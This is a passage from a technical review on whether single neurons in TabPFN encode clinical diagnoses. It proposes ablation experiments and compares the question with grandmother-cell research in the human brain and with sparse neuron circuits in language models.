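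The random sets contained as many features as the INR sets, but Sainsbury and colleagues did not match them for how often the features were active. Removing a rarely active feature has little effect, so the INR features could have larger effects simply because they are active more often.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that features resembling clinical syndromes are built from simpler features in earlier layers. Patching between pairs of source and target features had measurable effects later in the model. This supports a causal connection between features, but one feature can influence another without changing a patient's predicted outcome.

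The clearest positive result comes from language models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the direction they had calculated for the correct ICD chapter while the model wrote a diagnosis for a discharge note. They did this for 1,624 notes per model:

| Model | More correct diagnoses per hundred | Notes whose result changed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.1 | 74 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.3 | 136 | 0.001 |
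| Gemma-3-4B-it | 1.2 | 118 | 0.080 |

Random directions did not help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the results worse, so the gain depends on the chapter. For the first model, the net gain of 1.1 per hundred is 18 notes, so about 46 of the 74 changed results became correct and 28 became wrong. The researchers also had to know the correct chapter to choose the direction. They argue that a hospital often has such information, for instance from knowing which department is treating the patient.

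The same study shows that a readout is a poor guide to where an intervention will work. Almost every layer encoded the chapters about equally well, but steering the Qwen models worked best at layers roughly 60% to 85% of the way through. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the correct answer varied by 0.283 between the weakest and strongest steering at some layers, but by only 0.022 at others where the chapter was equally easy to read. A neuron's link to a diagnosis in one layer of TabPFN is therefore weak evidence of how much the neuron matters there.

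### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an ablation of TabPFN's selective neurons. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* cites Knauer and Rodner's correlational evidence as motivation, but ablates only heads and the vectors of whole column groups.

The experiment would be straightforward:

1. Select the neurons and their codes using one group of patients, and do everything else with another.
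2. Replace a neuron's activation with its mean in all new patients, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
3. Do the same with other neurons from that layer whose activations vary by a similar amount but have no particular link to the code.
4. Compare the change in the log-odds of the outcome for patients with and without the code.

Without the last step, the researcher could miss the effect. If $c$ in the earlier formula is the neuron's mean, the changes for patients above and below it cancel, and the average change over all patients is about zero. Suppose 2% of patients have depression, their average activation is one standard deviation above the overall mean, and $g_i$ is 0.3 per standard deviation. Ablation lowers the risk for a typical patient with depression from 20% to 15.6%, and raises it for a typical patient without depression from 20% to 20.1%. The researcher should also record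 the absolute size of each patient's change, since changes can cancel within a group too.

A difference between the groups would show that TabPFN uses the neuron, but not that the neuron represents depression. According to the formula, ablation affects two patients with the same activation equally, whatever their diagnoses. The groups could therefore differ because the neuron encodes heart rate or copies an input column. To address this, the comparison again needs patients with similar input values and the same forecast before ablation.

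A second intervention would help to tell the accounts apart. Among these matched patients, the researcher calculates the average difference between the target vectors of those with and without the code, and removes this entire direction from the layer. If TabPFN uses the diagnosis, the accounts predict the following:

| Account | Replacing the selective neuron by its mean | Removing the whole direction |
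|---|---|---|
| Localised code | Large change for patients with the code, far above that for the matched neurons | Hardly more change than from the neuron alone |
| Distributed code | Small change, similar to that for some of the matched neurons | Large change for patients with the code |
| Superposition | Usually a small change; if several codes share the neuron, patients with any of them change | Large change for patients with the code, and some change for patients with overlapping conditions |
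| No code for the diagnosis | Any change depends on heart rate or whatever else the neuron holds, and is the same for matched patients with and without the code | No consistent direction to remove once the patients are well matched |

If a code is distributed, intervening on a single neuron should have very little effect. In the earlier example of a random direction across 192 neurons, the largest weight was about 0.21, so replacing that neuron's activation with its mean would remove $0.21^2 \approx 4\%$ of the signal along the direction. In a localised code, replacing the neuron with the largest weight would remove nearly all of the signal.

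If neither intervention has an effect, TabPFN may still encode the diagnosis without using it for this outcome. If removing the direction has an effect but removing the neuron does not, the neuron alone is not essential, though other neurons might hold copies of its signal. The researcher could check for copies by removing the most strongly linked neurons one after another, as Zhou and colleagues did for image classes. In a further run, the researcher should remove the neuron in the labelled patients too, because predictions for new patients draw on the labelled patients' target vectors.

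The controls need as much care as the ablation itself. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends matched controls, data not used to select the components, and a continuous measure that still has room to change. It also shows that a small programming choice can spoil an ablation. Switching off channels after a layer had mixed its heads gave results that barely correlated with those from removing one head before the mixing ($r = 0.057$).

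Each neuron in a TabPFN layer can be compared with at most 191 others, so its p-value could not fall below 1/192, or about 0.005. That would not be low enough to remain significant after correction for testing all the neurons from the second search, of which there are up to 46. The researcher could add random directions with the same variance as the neuron to the comparison, since any number of them can be generated.

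Single neurons may still have effects too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) estimated the importance of neurons in a language model twice, using separate halves of the data. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.059 for single neurons, and reached 0.78 only for groups of about 100. That model has 8,960 feed-forward neurons per layer, so each of TabPFN's 192 coordinates may well matter more than one of those neurons. The researcher could test whether single-neuron effects in TabPFN are reliable by splitting the test patients into two halves and checking whether the same neurons have the largest effects in both.

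## Comparison with language models and the human brain

Other fields have had longer to interpret the pattern of many unselective neurons and a few selective ones. Neuroscientists have recorded thousands of human brain cells and found that most do not respond to anything in the test, while a few respond strongly to one person or object. Language model researchers have compared single neurons with learned dictionaries and intervened on the neurons.

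### The grandmother cell

Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a humorous story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a surgeon finds some 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a mother and removes them from a patient, who still knows what a mother is but can no longer conceive of his own mother. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells gnostic neurons.

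A grandmother cell responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. Gross allows for many cells with the same response, so a person could lose one or two and still recognise the grandmother. The opposite idea is ensemble coding, in which one cell responds to wrinkles and another to white hair, and only the pattern across cells identifies the grandmother. Gross's laboratory discovered cells in monkeys that respond to faces, but he concludes that most of them fail the strict definition of a grandmother cell because they also respond, more weakly, to other faces.

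*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-known candidates for localised coding in humans. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in eight patients with epilepsy to find where their seizures began. The researchers used these electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for memory, while the patients looked at about 90 pictures per session. They recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a few neighbouring cells whose signals the electrode couldn't separate.

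Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, meaning their firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level. On average, a responsive unit responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. The researchers classed 51 units as invariant because they responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for anything else. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

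Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects, and the sessions showed patients only a tiny fraction of the things they could recognise. The number of responses in such short sessions also makes grandmother cells unlikely. If each unit responded to just one of 10,000 familiar things, and a session covered about 94 of them, only about nine of the 993 units should have responded, but 132 did. The researchers chose some pictures to suit each patient, which raises the expected number, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

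### From tested to untested concepts

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this suspicion into an estimate. They define a cell's sparseness $a$ as the share of all the things a person can recognise to which the cell responds. If every value of $a$ is equally likely beforehand, and the cell responds to $r$ of $S$ pictures, then the probability density of $a$ is

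$$f(a) = (S+1)\binom{S}{r}a^r(1-a)^{S-r},$$

which has a mean of $(r+1)/(S+2)$. A cell that responds to one of 100 pictures therefore has an expected sparseness of about 2%. Even a cell that responds to none has an expected sparseness of about 1%.

These values are too high for most cells, because the calculation for one cell leaves out the cells that did not respond. Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled the cells in each session. Across 1,425 units and 34 sessions, the average sparseness was 0.54%. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so a typical cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them. A cell that appears to respond only to Jennifer Aniston in a half-hour session would probably respond to dozens of other things.

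The pooling assumes that all cells are equally sparse. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) found that this assumption fits later recordings extremely badly. The hippocampal data instead fit two groups of cells, with 7% responding to 2.6% of stimuli and 93% responding to about 0.1%. The small group would then produce about two thirds of all responses, so the cells that researchers notice respond to more stimuli than a typical cell does.

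The same reasoning applies to a TabPFN neuron with a clear link to just one of the 24 letter-level codes. Its expected sparseness is $2/26$, or about 8%, with a 90% probability that the true value is between 1.4% and 18%. If a researcher tested ten more concepts, the neuron would have about a 50% chance of responding to at least one. Pooling all neurons would lower this figure, but the two groups in the hippocampus are a reason not to, because a search picks out the neurons that respond most.

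The calculation also treats the 24 letters as a random sample of everything the neuron might respond to, but they are not random. TabPFN receives age and the triage nurse's urgency level as input columns, and both help it predict the outcome, so they are much more likely than a random concept to influence a neuron. Arrival by ambulance is not an input column, but a neuron that follows severity would also be linked to it.

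Knauer and Rodner note that their selectivity measure takes only the tested concepts into account. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Using the second search's measure, suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.05 for I (circulatory diseases) and an average of 0.004 for the other 23 letters. Its selectivity for I is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 23 \times 0.004} \approx 0.35,$$

more than eight times the even share. Now add three concepts to the list: age over 65, with a saliency of 0.30, high urgency, with 0.10, and arrival by ambulance, with 0.05. The selectivity for I falls to 0.08, and the neuron turns out to be mainly a detector of old age. Researchers could run this check with little effort by adding the 64 input columns and TabPFN's own forecast to the list of concepts.

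### Cells that respond to a region

A neuron that responds to several concepts on a list might be responding to a single thing that the list splits up. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with faces in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*. They showed 12 patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities and analysed 1,577 neurons. Of these, 155 distinguished between the celebrities, 53 by responding to one person and 102 by responding to several, about 2.5 on average.

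The researchers then used an artificial network trained on face recognition to arrange all 500 photographs on a map, with similar faces close together. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the celebrities to whom the cell responded fell within one region, which covered only about 2% to 10% of the map. Such a cell would look unselective in a list of names, although it responds to one kind of face. It responds to anyone with suitable features, so it is not a grandmother cell. But it responds to too few faces to fit a fully distributed code, in which each cell would respond to a large share of all faces.

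Some of the 155 cells are probably false positives. The first criterion was a difference in the cell's responses between celebrities at $p < 0.05$, which about 79 of 1,577 cells would meet by chance. The second required the response to at least one celebrity to be two standard deviations above the cell's average. With 50 celebrities, random variation alone would often produce that.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, raise a similar objection. They point out that the patients saw each photograph only once, and argue that the cells may respond to associations between people, such as having acted in the same films. They also consider the responses too late for visual processing, but the 438-millisecond delay they cite is for the cells that responded to one person. The cells with a region on the map responded after 264 milliseconds.

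The best evidence for regions comes from photographs of strangers. Cao and colleagues could test 26 cells with photographs that fell inside or outside the region they had already identified for each cell. The cells fired more for faces inside the region ($p = 0.008$), although the difference was small. Associations can't easily explain this result, because the patients knew nothing about these people.

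In TabPFN, an equivalent neuron would respond to older patients with low oxygen and several recent admissions. Like the neuron for fluid build-up in the earlier example, it would have low selectivity for any single ICD code. Researchers could map patients by their 64 input columns, use one group of patients to find the region of the map where a neuron responds, and test that region on another group. They would need untrained networks for comparison, because patients with nearly identical inputs will usually have similar activations even if the weights are random.

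Rare selective neurons are therefore nothing unusual:

| Search | Neurons examined | Neurons that stood out | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | 993 units | 51 (5%) | Responds to different pictures of one person or thing |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,577 cells | 155 (10%) | Distinguishes between 50 people |
| Second TabPFN search | 4,608 readings of 192 coordinates | At most 46 (1%) | Exceeds the best scores in shuffled records |

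The criteria differ too much for the percentages to show which system is more selective. The brain studies also had an advantage, because each brain cell is a physical unit with its own firing threshold, whereas a coordinate of TabPFN's running vector is not a physical unit and has no threshold of its own.

A brain region with selective cells can also have a distributed code. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in the medial temporal lobe and trained classifiers on their joint activity. The classifiers recognised the category of pictures left out of training. Arruda and Quian Quiroga still describe the code in the hippocampus as sparse, and contrast it with more distributed representations in the neocortex. In a sparse code, a small share of the cells represents each concept, but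 that share can be millions of cells, and each cell helps represent many concepts.

### Feed-forward neurons in language models

Many researchers who study language models had given up on single neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons of the two used the wrong neurons. A feed-forward network first calculates the activations of its internal units, then mixes them into an output, which it adds to the running vector. Earlier work compared autoencoders with the coordinates of that output, whereas Arora and colleagues used the internal units.

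Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each neuron $v$, they estimated its contribution to this preference $m$ from pairs of sentences that differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent":

$$\text{contribution} = (v_{\text{parents}} - v_{\text{parent}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

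This multiplies how much the neuron's activation changes by how strongly the preference depends on it. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all others to their average activation and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference with every neuron at its average. A value of 1 means that the kept neurons are enough to reproduce the full model's preference. They also did the reverse, ablating only the chosen neurons to see whether the preference disappeared.

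About 200 feed-forward neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests in new sentences, which is similar to the number of autoencoder features needed. The researchers needed about 100 times as many coordinates of the feed-forward output as neurons. Two Gemma models gave similar results. The improvement came partly from the choice of neurons and partly from a better way of calculating the gradient.

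In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers scaled down the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. These results are less rigorous than those on grammar, because the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose a suitable scaling strength for each group.

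A neuron can be among the 200 that matter for grammatical number and also respond to many unrelated things, so the study does not show that each neuron represents one concept. If it takes 200 neurons to control even a yes-or-no property like singular versus plural, the code is sparse but not localised.

### What this means for TabPFN

The neurons in both TabPFN searches are coordinates of the running vector. Arora and colleagues also tested such coordinates in Llama, and needed considerably larger sets of them than of feed-forward neurons. They suggest that feed-forward neurons do better because they have privileged axes.

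The way a feed-forward network writes to the running vector shows how a search could miss a localised code. Leaving out constants and LayerNorm, the step is

$$a_k = \varphi(r_k \cdot h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \sum_k a_k d_k.$$

Feed-forward neuron $k$ takes a weighted sum of the running vector $h$, applies the threshold-like function $\varphi$, and adds its direction $d_k$ to $h$ in proportion to the result. Suppose this neuron detects shock perfectly. If $d_k$ points in a random direction, the shock signal is spread over all 192 coordinates of $h$, and no single coordinate represents it. Both TabPFN searches would indicate a distributed code, even though one neuron in the same layer had identified every case.

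A search of the feed-forward neurons would cover 9,216 neurons in either version and could use the same patients, codes and shuffling test as the second search. The model's design does not make these neurons near-copies of one another, the way it does with the coordinates of the running vector, so 46 significant neurons would be better evidence of 46 separate detectors.

The most informative result would be a feed-forward neuron that predicts a diagnosis in new patients almost as well as a probe on the whole layer, when no single coordinate of the running vector does. The published searches could not have found such a localised code. If even the best feed-forward neurons predicted the diagnosis much less accurately than the probe, a distributed code would become more likely. The search would still need the input columns as a control.

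Researchers could also borrow the causal test. They would compare patients who have a code with similar patients who do not, keep the feed-forward neurons that contribute most to the difference in forecast, and set each of the others to its average activation. The fewer neurons needed to preserve the difference, the more concentrated the information TabPFN uses. The test would miss much of TabPFN's computation, which takes place in attention between patients.

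### Whether a few selective neurons are enough

An auditor doesn't need to find every neuron that encodes a concept. In Llama, Arora and colleagues changed the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron, and in most of 50 questions the top answer switched from the capital to the state, even though many other neurons took part in the same task. Similarly, if ablating one TabPFN neuron changed the forecasts for patients with depression far more than those for comparable patients, the auditor would have good reason to investigate, even if a hundred other neurons carried the same information. Searching for single neurons also takes little compute, so an auditor loses little by starting there.

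However, a distributed code also produces a few neurons that look selective, as the example of a random direction showed. In the brain recordings, a selective neuron may also respond to many things that were not tested. Similarly, a neuron labelled "depression" in a clinical model may actually respond to age or earlier admissions.

The second argument is stronger for the neurons found so far. Their labels come from a list of ICD codes that leaves out age and urgency, and nobody has published evidence that changing these neurons alters a forecast. Researchers labelled the Llama neuron through an intervention, and it is a kind of neuron that neither TabPFN search examined.
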